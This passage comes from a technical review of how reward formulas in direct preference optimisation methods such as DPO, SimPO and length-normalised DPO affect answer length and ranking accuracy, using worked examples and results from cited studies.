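The plain sum ranks the pair wrongly, even though the winner's tokens are more probable on average. If training changes only the winner, it must raise the winner's average log probability above −0.6 to correct the ranking, which takes the typical token probability from 0.37 to about 0.55. If it changes only the loser, it must lower the loser's average below −2.0, which takes the typical token probability from 0.30 to about 0.14. Meng and colleagues argue that a summed reward therefore inflates the probabilities of long sequences and raises the risk of degeneration, in which output breaks down into repetition or gibberish.

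The sum also affects how much each pair counts in training. In CPO, as in DPO, the weight of a pair in each update is $\sigma(\text{loser's score} - \text{winner's score})$. With a beta of 0.1, the longer winner here scores −10 and the shorter loser −6, so the weight is σ(4), or 0.98. If the shorter answer were the winner, the weight would be σ(−4), or 0.02. Apart from the imitation term, the policy would learn almost entirely from pairs in which the longer answer won.

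Subtracting the reference model's log probability removes most of this problem. DPO's log ratios of 10 and −2.5 rank the pair correctly, and at the start of training every log ratio is zero, however long the answer is. Meng and colleagues describe this as an implicit form of length normalisation, as does *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

It is incomplete because the log ratio is still a sum. A gain of 0.1 per token adds up to 10 in an answer of 100 tokens and 20 in an answer of 200. Ahrabian and colleagues also note that the variance of the log ratio grows with length. Answers often get longer under DPO. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), for instance, the average answer of an 8-billion-parameter model grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens.

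The two averaged scores also rank the pair correctly. Neither changes when an answer gets longer if the added tokens have the same average as the rest.

### SimPO and the effect of removing its length normalisation

SimPO is the best-known method with an averaged reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

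Meng and colleagues give a second reason for this choice, besides the problem with sums. A deployed model generates text without a reference model, and they say that the average log probability approximately guides generation. This is true of beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by that average. But chatbots usually sample one token at a time, as Meng and colleagues' own models did on AlpacaEval, and sampling does not use an average over the whole answer. The argument about length is therefore stronger. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO.

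Meng and colleagues trained two models with and without the division by length to test its effect. Mistral-Base is a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned and then trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of rated answers from various models. Mistral-Instruct is an existing chat model of the same size, which they trained on pairs of its own answers. They evaluated both models on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical queries and does not correct its win rate for length. The two benchmarks report length on different scales.

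| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 1,868 | 16.6% | 699 |
| Mistral-Base, no normalisation | 11.9% | 13.2% | 2,345 | 9.4% | 851 |
| Mistral-Instruct, SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 | 21.0% | 539 |
| Mistral-Instruct, no normalisation | 19.1% | 19.7% | 2,067 | 16.3% | 679 |

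Without normalisation, the models produced long and repetitive text, and their length-controlled win rates fell below DPO's 15.1% and 26.8%. Meng and colleagues say that normalisation shortened answers by up to 25% in most cases, but the largest reduction in the table is 21%. The 25% figure roughly matches the increase in length from removing normalisation. Mistral-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval were an exception, at 6% longer with normalisation than without it.

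Removing the division also changes the scale of the reward, since a sum over hundreds of tokens is hundreds of times larger than an average. Part of the damage could therefore come from a beta that no longer suits the formula. CPO partly tests this because Meng and colleagues tuned its beta separately, between 0.01 and 0.1. It still reached only 9.8% on Mistral-Base and 23.8% on Mistral-Instruct, where its answers were 48% longer than SimPO's. CPO also has an imitation term, so the two methods differ in more than normalisation, but a summed reward seems a poor choice even with a suitable beta. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes another averaged reward without a reference model, also found that removing normalisation lowered scores on most benchmarks.

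### Correlation with length and actual answer length

Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the average log probability and length of held-out answers. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The starting model's correlation was similar to SimPO's. A high correlation means that the policy assigns higher probabilities to the tokens of longer answers, the inflation one would expect from a summed reward. In training pairs where the winner was shorter than the loser, the model without normalisation gave the winner a lower average log probability than the loser.

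These figures describe how a policy scores existing texts, and they are a poor guide to what it writes. The length of a new answer depends on when the policy makes the end-of-text token probable, and a correlation across finished answers does not measure this directly. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote, and their AlpacaEval lengths show how wide it is:

| | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO relative to DPO |
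|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | +26% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | +21% |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | +13% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | −3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better-labelled pairs | 1,920 | 2,000 | 1,777 | −11% |

SimPO produced longer answers than DPO in three of the four original settings, and it doubled the length of Mistral-Base's answers. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that SimPO improves quality without substantially increasing length. But in the last row, where a stronger reward model had chosen the winners and losers, SimPO matched DPO's raw win rate of 47.5% with shorter answers.

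Meng and colleagues say that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and they consider this a more telling sign. Their results show this in three of the four original settings, but on Mistral-Instruct the length-controlled rate is 32.1% and the raw rate is 34.8%. DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four settings, so the pattern does not distinguish SimPO from DPO.

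### Length-normalised DPO

LN-DPO keeps the reference model and divides each log ratio by the length of its answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The derivation of DPO does not carry over to this loss, because the term $\beta \log Z$ no longer cancels once it is divided by two different lengths. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a length-normalised probability is no longer a true probability. LN-DPO is therefore a practical correction, and only experiments can justify it.

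The reward gap in LN-DPO is beta times the difference between the gap in average log probability under the policy and the same gap under the reference model. In the worked example, this difference is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 before multiplying by beta. Ahrabian and colleagues describe LN-DPO as SimPO with a target margin that varies from pair to pair. If the reference model already gives the winner a higher average log probability, the reward gap is positive only when the policy's gap is larger than the reference model's.

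Meng and colleagues found that length normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's, but lowered it on Mistral-Instruct from 26.8% to 21.7%. They point out that winning and losing responses differed markedly in length in the Mistral-Base data but were similar in length in the Mistral-Instruct data. This suggests that normalisation helps when there is a length bias to correct and can do harm otherwise.

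*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, helped to make LN-DPO popular. Its developers compared several algorithms on an early checkpoint, using UltraFeedback and an average over a set of benchmarks:

| | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| LN-DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

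Only LN-DPO improved on the starting model, and the developers chose it for the final models. But the comparison was uneven because it included six LN-DPO runs and only one DPO run. LN-DPO also produced the worst result. With beta at 5 and the same learning rate, it scored 57.3 after one pass through the data and 53.4 after three. This 3.9-point drop is larger than the 2.1-point gap between the best LN-DPO run and the DPO run, which also used three passes.

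The final Tülu 3 models used a beta of 5, and this value has since become common. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026) both report it for length-normalised training. It is much larger than the 0.01 to 0.1 usual in DPO because it offsets the division by length. For an answer of 500 tokens, a beta of 5 on the average log probability has the same effect as a beta of 0.01 on the sum. In the worked example, raising the beta in LN-DPO from 0.1 to 5 increases the gap from 0.015 to 0.75 and the predicted preference from 50.4% to 68%.

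*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which gives some tokens more weight than others, found that adding length normalisation significantly lowered scores on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a small benchmark of chat questions. It also notes that dividing by length effectively reduces beta. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning beta again whenever normalisation is added or removed.

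Some developers normalise by length because of known flaws in their data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a run on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with 647 preference pairs, of which 447 concerned style. The policy could have ranked those 447 correctly by length alone, so the researchers divided by length. The name "DPO" does not always identify the formula in use. For example, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective inherently length-normalised, which is true of the Tülu variant it uses but not of the original loss.

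The same difficulty with scale arises outside the reward. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to DPO and SimPO that keeps the combined probability of a pair's two answers close to its starting value. With ordinary probabilities, the combined value in the worked example would be $e^{-100} + e^{-60}$, and the longer answer's share would be negligible. The penalty therefore uses the sum of the geometric means, which are 0.37 and 0.30.

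### Does averaging create length incentives of its own?

Dividing the summed reward by length removes its bias, according to *Limite 1B*, but the average still depends on length because later tokens in an answer tend to be easier to predict. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) grouped tokens by position and found that the average log probability rose steadily from the beginning of a response to its end. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) also reports an increase, of roughly 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth, though a rise that steep cannot last long because a log probability cannot exceed zero.

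Long answers can therefore have an advantage in average log probability that is unrelated to quality. Suppose a 100-token answer with an average of −1.0 is extended with a stock closing phrase of 20 highly predictable tokens, each with a log probability of −0.1. The sum falls slightly, from −100 to −102, but the average rises from −1.0 to −0.85.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, describe the opposite risk, that a policy learns to cut bad answers short. They conjecture that for many coherent answers, the average log probability rises with length, and show such a trend on UltraFeedback for two base models. Training is meant to lower the loser's average. Suppose a 50-token loser averages −1.4 over its first half and −1.0 over its second, for an overall average of −1.2. Stopping halfway would lower the average to −1.4 and so reduce the loss, without the policy learning what was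 wrong with the answer. Gupta and colleagues call this the URSLA shortcut, after the conjecture's full name, "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion". To counter it, they penalise the probability of the end-of-text token in answers that are shorter than others to the same prompt.

The premise is better supported than the shortcut. In offline training the losing answers are fixed, so an update can change the probabilities of their tokens but not their length. A policy could still lower a losing answer's score by making an early stop more probable, since this takes probability away from the tokens that come next in the answer. But raising the probability of any other token would do the same, so it is unclear why training should prefer early stopping. The shortcut is more plausible when the policy writes new answers between rounds of training.

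In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-Base, a stronger end-of-text penalty produced longer answers, and a moderate one gave the best win rates. Their best REFA variant reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.6%, compared with the 21.5% that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO. But REFA also learns from several good and bad answers per prompt rather than a single pair, so the gain doesn't show how much the shortcut matters. SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval also show no general trend towards shorter lengths.

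LN-DPO should be less exposed to both effects. Later tokens are also easier for the reference model to predict, so subtracting its log probabilities removes much of the trend. This protection weakens as the policy moves away from the reference.

### Comparisons with tuned settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods, trying at least six values of beta for each and up to four learning rates per value. Many papers carefully tune only the new method and leave the baseline at its default settings. On UltraFeedback, the best beta was between 0.003 and 0.01 for DPO and between 1 and 2 for SimPO. SimPO's larger beta is expected because it averages log probabilities over tokens, while DPO sums them. On mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5 models, SimPO's best beta was 20.

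Their study focuses on a different distinction. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, whereas a pointwise loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down separately. Since some methods of each type average over tokens, one can arrange the results by both features. These are Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with uncertainties of up to about two points in either direction:

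| | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | DPO 19.0%, IPO 19.1% | SimPO 21.5%, ORPO 20.9% |
| Pointwise loss | APO-Zero 17.3%, Cal-DPO 15.2%, NCA 15.1% | ASFT 13.5% |

Among pairwise methods, those that average scored about two points higher, which is within the uncertainty. The only pointwise method that averages did worst of all. Pairwise methods consistently beat pointwise ones at this size and on Mistral 7B, but the two groups were not clearly separated on a smaller 3-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by continuing to adjust the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. The summed scores in the table are all relative to a reference model, so the result is not evidence for using a plain summed log probability.

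The study also casts some doubt on SimPO's original lead over DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned DPO too, but the lowest beta they tried was 0.01. In their Mistral 7B experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base model and data sets, and their best beta for DPO was 0.005. Their DPO model had a length-controlled win rate of more than 22%, compared with 15.1% for Meng and colleagues' DPO model. The two teams' set-ups differ in other details, such as sampling temperature, so beta may not account for the whole difference.

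Other comparisons have produced mixed results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model's answer counted as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's, and searched over learning rates and SimPO's own parameters. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in about 240 runs.

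| | Model and test | DPO | SimPO | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-Base 7B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 15.1 | 21.5 | Both, DPO over a narrow range of beta |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 21.5 | Both, over a wide range of beta |
| *Tulu 3* | Early checkpoint, benchmark average | 55.2 | 52.9 | One DPO run, two SimPO runs |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Tülu 3 8B, average of 11 benchmarks | 63.4 | 62.4 | Separate search for SimPO |
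| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 49.1 | 38.7 | None, beta of 0.1 for both |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 83.9 | 85.8 | None, beta of 0.1 for both |

SimPO does better on the chat benchmarks and slightly worse on the two broad averages, which include tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Li compared 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None was significantly better than the original DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse.

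That result is weak evidence about how a well-tuned SimPO performs. Li used a beta of 0.1 for every method and a target margin of 0.5 for SimPO, so the winner's average log probability per token had to exceed the loser's by 5 to meet the target. In Meng and colleagues' settings, the target gap was between 0.12 and 0.8. The reversal at 7 billion parameters is also uncertain because a bug made runs with different random seeds identical. After fixing it, Li repeated only the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter experiments.

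The most direct evidence on length comes from Ahrabian and colleagues, who ran a grid search for DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium. They trained on one set of safety and helpfulness data and tested on prompts from another. With each method at its best settings, average scores from a separate reward model were within 3% of one another, but DPO's answers averaged 120 tokens, LN-DPO's 101 and SimPO's 92. The two normalised methods also stayed closer to the starting model, with KL divergences 26% and 21% lower than DPO's.

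The search was slightly unequal because SimPO's extra parameter gave it 24 combinations of beta and margin, while DPO had five values of beta and LN-DPO six. The 256-token limit on answers may have hidden part of the difference in length. The advantage in length shrank as Ahrabian and colleagues included less successful settings. Across the best quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced very long answers more often than DPO, so dividing by length reliably shortened answers only when the other settings were well chosen.

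## Why DPO produces longer answers

DPO lengthens answers far more than the length gaps in its training data would suggest. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH and Reddit TL;DR, using three values of beta for each dataset, and sampled 256 answers from every trained policy. These answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, where preferred answers are only 5% to 8% longer than rejected ones.

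Most of the growth in answer length came early in training. In a run on the HH dataset with a beta of 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same time. During the rest of the two epochs, only length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the model first learned to write longer answers, which raised the win rate because the judge favours them, and missed features that are harder to learn. In a parallel run with a length penalty, answers hardly grew and the win rate improved throughout, which fits this view.

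Later studies mostly found smaller increases. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, and Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained on UltraFeedback. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, used MultiPref, which records the individual judgments of 227 human annotators. Lengths are in tokens:

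| | Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | 262 | 372 | +42% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 421 | 422 | 0% |
| Liu, Bai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Base, fine-tuned | 167 | 235 | +41% |
| Liu, Bai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | +21% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | +33% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | +22% |

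Lu and colleagues think that Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers stayed the same length because its developer had already trained it thoroughly on preferences. But Liu, Bai and colleagues saw answers grow 21% longer with the same model and data set, so earlier preference training does not always prevent longer answers.

Researchers have attributed DPO's longer answers to the length gap in the data, and also to the way DPO sums its reward over tokens, how that reward behaves on answers outside the training data, and the equal weight it gives to early and late tokens.

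### Token counts and the reference model

DPO's reward is a sum over tokens, and the reference model offsets only part of the resulting effect of length. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, describe the reference term as a margin that adapts to each pair. It removes the length effect that existed before training, but not the one that training adds. Suppose training has changed the winner's log probability by $a$ per token on average and the loser's by $b$. With lengths $T_w$ and $T_l$, the reward gap is

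$$\beta\,(a\,T_w - b\,T_l).$$

Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overestimates the reward gap when the preferred answer is longer and underestimates it when the preferred answer is shorter. They argue that pairs with longer preferred answers therefore contribute more to training, which makes the policy verbose. They introduce SamPO, a variant of DPO that samples the same number of tokens from each answer.

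The argument is incomplete. First, a wider gap between the two rewards lowers a pair's weight in the update, which is $\sigma(\text{loser's reward} - \text{winner's reward})$. Second, a longer winner does not always widen the gap. If one answer has 200 tokens and the other 100, the gap when the longer one wins minus the gap when the shorter one wins is $100\,\beta\,(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the winner's and loser's changes per token. This difference can be negative. The table shows both cases with a beta of 0.1 and a winner's change per token that is always 0.04 higher than the loser's.

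| Change per token | Gap, longer winner | Weight | Gap, shorter winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner +0.03, loser −0.01 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Winner −0.01, loser −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 0.29 |

The first row matches Lu and colleagues' description of the gap, but the pair with the longer winner gets the smaller weight. In the second row, both answers have become less probable, and the pair with the longer winner gets about one and a half times the weight of the other pair. The second case is common in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) notes that in several studies the rewards of both winners and losers fell during DPO training.

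Shao and colleagues plotted the DPO loss of 1,000 pairs against the difference in length and found higher losses where the winner was longer, which also points to the second row. A higher loss means a smaller reward gap and a larger weight. DPO would therefore learn more from pairs with longer winners, even if shorter answers won half the time, assuming the changes per token are the same in both kinds of pair.

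Liu, Bai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each whole answer and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}.$$

Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so DPO's loss is more sensitive to the probability of the longer answer in each pair. One argument is that training therefore mainly raises that probability when the longer answer is preferred and mainly lowers it when the longer answer is rejected. Lowering it does not necessarily make the shorter, preferred answer more likely, so on this view DPO learns to write long answers from the first kind of pair but does not learn to write short ones from the second.

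The derivative is correct, but training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities of whole answers directly. The chain rule therefore multiplies each derivative by the answer's own probability, which cancels the ratio and leaves the gradients of the two log probabilities with equal and opposite weights. If the ratio carried over to the update, then in the earlier example, where the winner's log probability is −100 and the loser's is −60, the winner's gradient would have $e^{40}$ times the loser's weight, and DPO would effectively ignore the shorter answer.

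An experiment in the same paper is more informative. Liu, Bai and colleagues' variant, LD-DPO, reduces the influence of excess tokens, meaning those beyond the length of the shorter answer. They applied the reduction to Llama 3 8B Instruct in winners only, in losers only, and in both, and measured answer length in tokens on three benchmarks:

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
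| Starting model | 255 | 326 | 470 |
| DPO | 323 | 393 | 560 |
| Reduction in winners only | 302 | 352 | 526 |
| Reduction in losers only | 283 | 351 | 523 |
| Reduction in both | 247 | 308 | 485 |

Winners and losers contributed about equally on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and losers contributed more on MT-Bench. This conflicts with Liu, Bai and colleagues' claim that verbosity comes mainly from raising the probability of longer winners. The result for losers is also surprising at first, because lowering the probability of a long loser should discourage length, so lowering it less should lead to longer answers.

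DPO may produce longer answers because of how it weights pairs. When a long loser becomes less probable, its many tokens quickly widen the reward gap, the pair's weight drops, and the policy learns little more from the short winner. In the second row of the earlier table, halving the influence of the loser's last 100 tokens would reduce the gap from 0.9 to 0.65 and raise the weight from 0.29 to 0.34.

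Lu and colleagues tested the role of token counts by training Tülu 2 13B with DPO on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training. It rose to 51.0 with longer preferred answers and fell to 40.6 with shorter ones. With the shorter ones, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, dropped from 37% to 6%. When they used SamPO instead of DPO on that subset, the average recovered to 49.7.

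The recovery is good evidence that the summed reward handles such pairs badly, since the data stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about verbosity, because a fall in accuracy does not measure answer length. The two subsets may also differ in their prompts and in how much better the winners are than the losers.

### Extrapolation beyond the preference data

Park and colleagues propose instead that the implicit reward extrapolates badly to answers unlike those in the data. They computed this reward for the data set's preferred answers, its rejected answers and the policy's own answers. Length had little or no relation to the reward for either the preferred or the rejected answers. For the policy's own answers, a linear regression on length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance, even in models trained with a length penalty. A developer who checked the implicit reward only on the preference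 data would have seen almost no length bias.

Some of this correlation would appear in any policy that has moved away from its reference model. When a policy generates an answer, the expected log ratio of each new token equals the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. The sum of the log ratios therefore tends to grow with the answer's length. One of Ferrara and colleagues' DPO models had an average KL divergence of 0.033 per token on its own answers. At that rate, the log ratios would total about 6.6 over 200 tokens and 13.2 over 400. The argument does not apply to the data set's answers, because the policy did not generate them.

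A DPO policy is, by construction, the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. If training makes the policy's answers longer, that reward must be higher for long answers, whatever caused the change. The regression therefore describes the trained policy's length bias but does not explain its cause.

The DPO loss does not directly constrain answers outside the data, so a policy can move towards them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain A beating B once and B beating A once. The loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal rewards. A policy that gives A and B a probability of one half each satisfies this, but so does one that makes both very unlikely and nearly always answers C, which is not in the data.

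They found similar behaviour in a toy experiment with a small recurrent network and a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the probability goes to longer answers because a policy with limited capacity relies on simple features, and length is one of the simplest. They repeated the regression with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR. Length explained more of the reward for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the policy had stayed closer to the reference.

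These comparisons are better evidence for the extrapolation account than the 30% to 46% figure, because neither is an obvious result of a sum growing with length. However, they measure the share of variance that length explains, not the number of extra tokens. In Park and colleagues' runs, a smaller beta, which allows more drift, led to longer answers.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses synthetic preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge, reports an extreme case. Under its modified version of DPO, some responses ran to the maximum length. They typically gave the requested answer about 6% of the way through and then repeated an explanatory sentence until the limit. The paper identifies this as the extrapolation that Park and colleagues described.

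### Early and late tokens

DPO gives the log ratio of every token the same weight, regardless of position. Shao and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because early tokens matter more for preferences. They compared three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters with their DPO-trained versions. The KL divergence between each pair was largest at the start of an answer and gradually declined. Late tokens already had average probabilities of about 0.9, so Shao and colleagues expect most of the benefit of preference training to come from early tokens.

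If Shao and colleagues are right, a long answer's later tokens add to its reward but provide little evidence about which answer is better. They therefore multiply the log ratio at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With their best value of 0.98, the weight falls to 0.13 after 100 tokens and 0.02 after 200.

This change also removes most of the effect of token counts. The token weights in an answer never add up to more than 50, and a 200-token answer has only 13% more total weight than a 100-token one, compared with twice as much in DPO. Shao and colleagues found that the decay evened out the loss between pairs with longer and shorter winners, but either the emphasis on early tokens or the near-equal totals could have caused this. They also tried values of $\gamma$ above 1, which favour late tokens, and win rates fell below DPO's. This is evidence that token position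 affects quality, but not that it causes verbosity.

The decline in KL divergence counts somewhat against the idea that late tokens inflate the reward. Where DPO has barely changed the model's predictions, the tokens the model generates usually have log ratios close to zero. Hundreds of these small log ratios can still add up, but each contributes less than that of a token near the beginning.

### Length growth in iterative DPO

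Iterative DPO repeats training in rounds and usually builds each round's pairs from the current policy's answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round used existing answers from a public data set. In later rounds, the policy generated two answers to each prompt and a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the winner.

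By the third round, the average answer on AlpacaEval had grown from the starting model's 1,376 characters to about 5,600, a factor of about 1.6 per round. GPT-4's answers averaged about 2,000. The longest answers contained pointless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. The win rate against GPT-4 was 57.6%, but only 45.5% after controlling for length, so the judge's preference for length accounted for a good part of the apparent success.

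Growth in answer length can compound when DPO is repeated over several rounds. Each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, so the implicit reward no longer measures drift from the original model, whose answers were shorter. The new preference pairs also come from a policy that already writes long answers, and a reward model with a length bias will keep scoring the longer answer in each pair higher.

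The only step of iterative DPO that Lu and colleagues' version includes is updating the reference model during training, so their results give some idea of how much that step affects length. Compared with ordinary DPO, answers grew from 372 to 400 tokens on Tülu 2 13B and shrank from 422 to 403 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. With Pythia 2.8B, they grew from 250 to 254 tokens on HH and from 54 to 67 on TL;DR. These changes, from −5% to +24%, are far below the growth that Liu, Zhou and colleagues saw. Fresh answers and the reward model's choices may therefore add more length than updating the reference model does, although the two studies used different models and data.

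### Do longer winners explain the growth?

A common explanation for DPO's verbosity, and the one Shao and colleagues use to introduce the problem, is that winners in the data tend to be longer than losers. Length does often change in the direction the data favours. In *Style-Debiased DPO*'s experiments with multiple-choice questions, many losing answers were long and correct, and ordinary DPO cut the average answer from 28 words to 15. The choice of labels also affects length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, GPT-4o relabelled pairs in which the larger model's answer had originally been the winner. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favoured longer answers.

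The size of the change is harder to explain this way, as the doubling on HH shows. Ferrara and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because MultiPref's annotators favoured length and Markdown formatting about equally. Answers at least 1.5 times as long as their rivals won about 73% of the time, and so did answers with Markdown formatting against those without it. Despite these similar preferences, DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers but raised its share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error.

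The comparison between Markdown and length is imperfect because an answer either contains Markdown or doesn't, while its length can keep growing, and because the researchers had adjusted the formatting rate for length. DPO's implicit reward did reflect the preference for Markdown, even though the policy's answers hardly changed.

To see how much of the growth came from the annotators' preference for length, Ferrara and colleagues gave that preference its own parameter. Their method predicts that an annotator prefers the recorded winner with probability

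$$\sigma\big(u + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big),$$

where $u$ is DPO's reward gap, $\delta$ is 1 for an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its rival and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is a bias that training estimates along with the policy. If $\theta$ is 0.8, close to the value for the small model, a pair with a much longer winner starts with a weight of 0.31 and a pair with a much shorter winner starts with 0.69. In DPO both start at 0.5.

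This removed between 45% and 51% of the added length in both models. The small model's implicit reward then predicted annotators' choices about equally well whether or not the answers differed greatly in length, so little of the measured bias remained. The small model's answers were still 47 to 53 tokens longer than the starting model's.

The remaining half may not come from DPO's formula. Pairs with smaller length differences received no correction, and some of the better answers may have been longer for good reasons. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether longer answers are really better or all annotators share a bias towards them. The half that disappeared is therefore an estimate that depends on how the method separates bias from real quality.

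Experiments that change the token counts do not isolate a single cause either. LD-DPO's full correction removed 85 tokens on AlpacaEval, more than the 67 that DPO had added. However, reducing the influence of the extra tokens in a longer preferred answer also weakens any preference for length in the labels. SamPO equalises the token counts without changing the labels, but its effect on length was inconsistent. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, it shortened answers relative to DPO in three settings but lengthened them on TL;DR from 54 to 70 tokens. In Ferrara and colleagues' tests, SamPO's answers were 9% longer than DPO's on the small model and about the same length on the larger one. Unequal token counts are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of verbosity. The evidence for extrapolation and for the role of late tokens is still mostly correlational.

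## How the reward formula affects ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the trained policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The DPO loss does not depend directly on ranking accuracy, because it falls whenever the preferred answer gains more log probability relative to the reference model than the rejected answer does, even if the rejected answer remains more probable.

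### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Raw ranking accuracy compares the total log probabilities of the two answers. The length-normalised version compares their averages per token. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the winner has the higher reward, which in DPO means the higher log ratio to the reference model. These measures can disagree on the same pair. The first row of the table is the pair from the earlier comparison of formulas, with a winner of 100 tokens and a loser of 50. In the other two rows, both answers have 100 tokens.

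| | Policy, winner and loser | Reference, winner and loser | Raw ranking | Length-normalised ranking | DPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner twice as long | −100, −60 | −110, −57.5 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Reference favours the loser | −115, −105 | −120, −100 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Winner has lost probability | −90, −100 | −80, −100 | Right | Right | Wrong |

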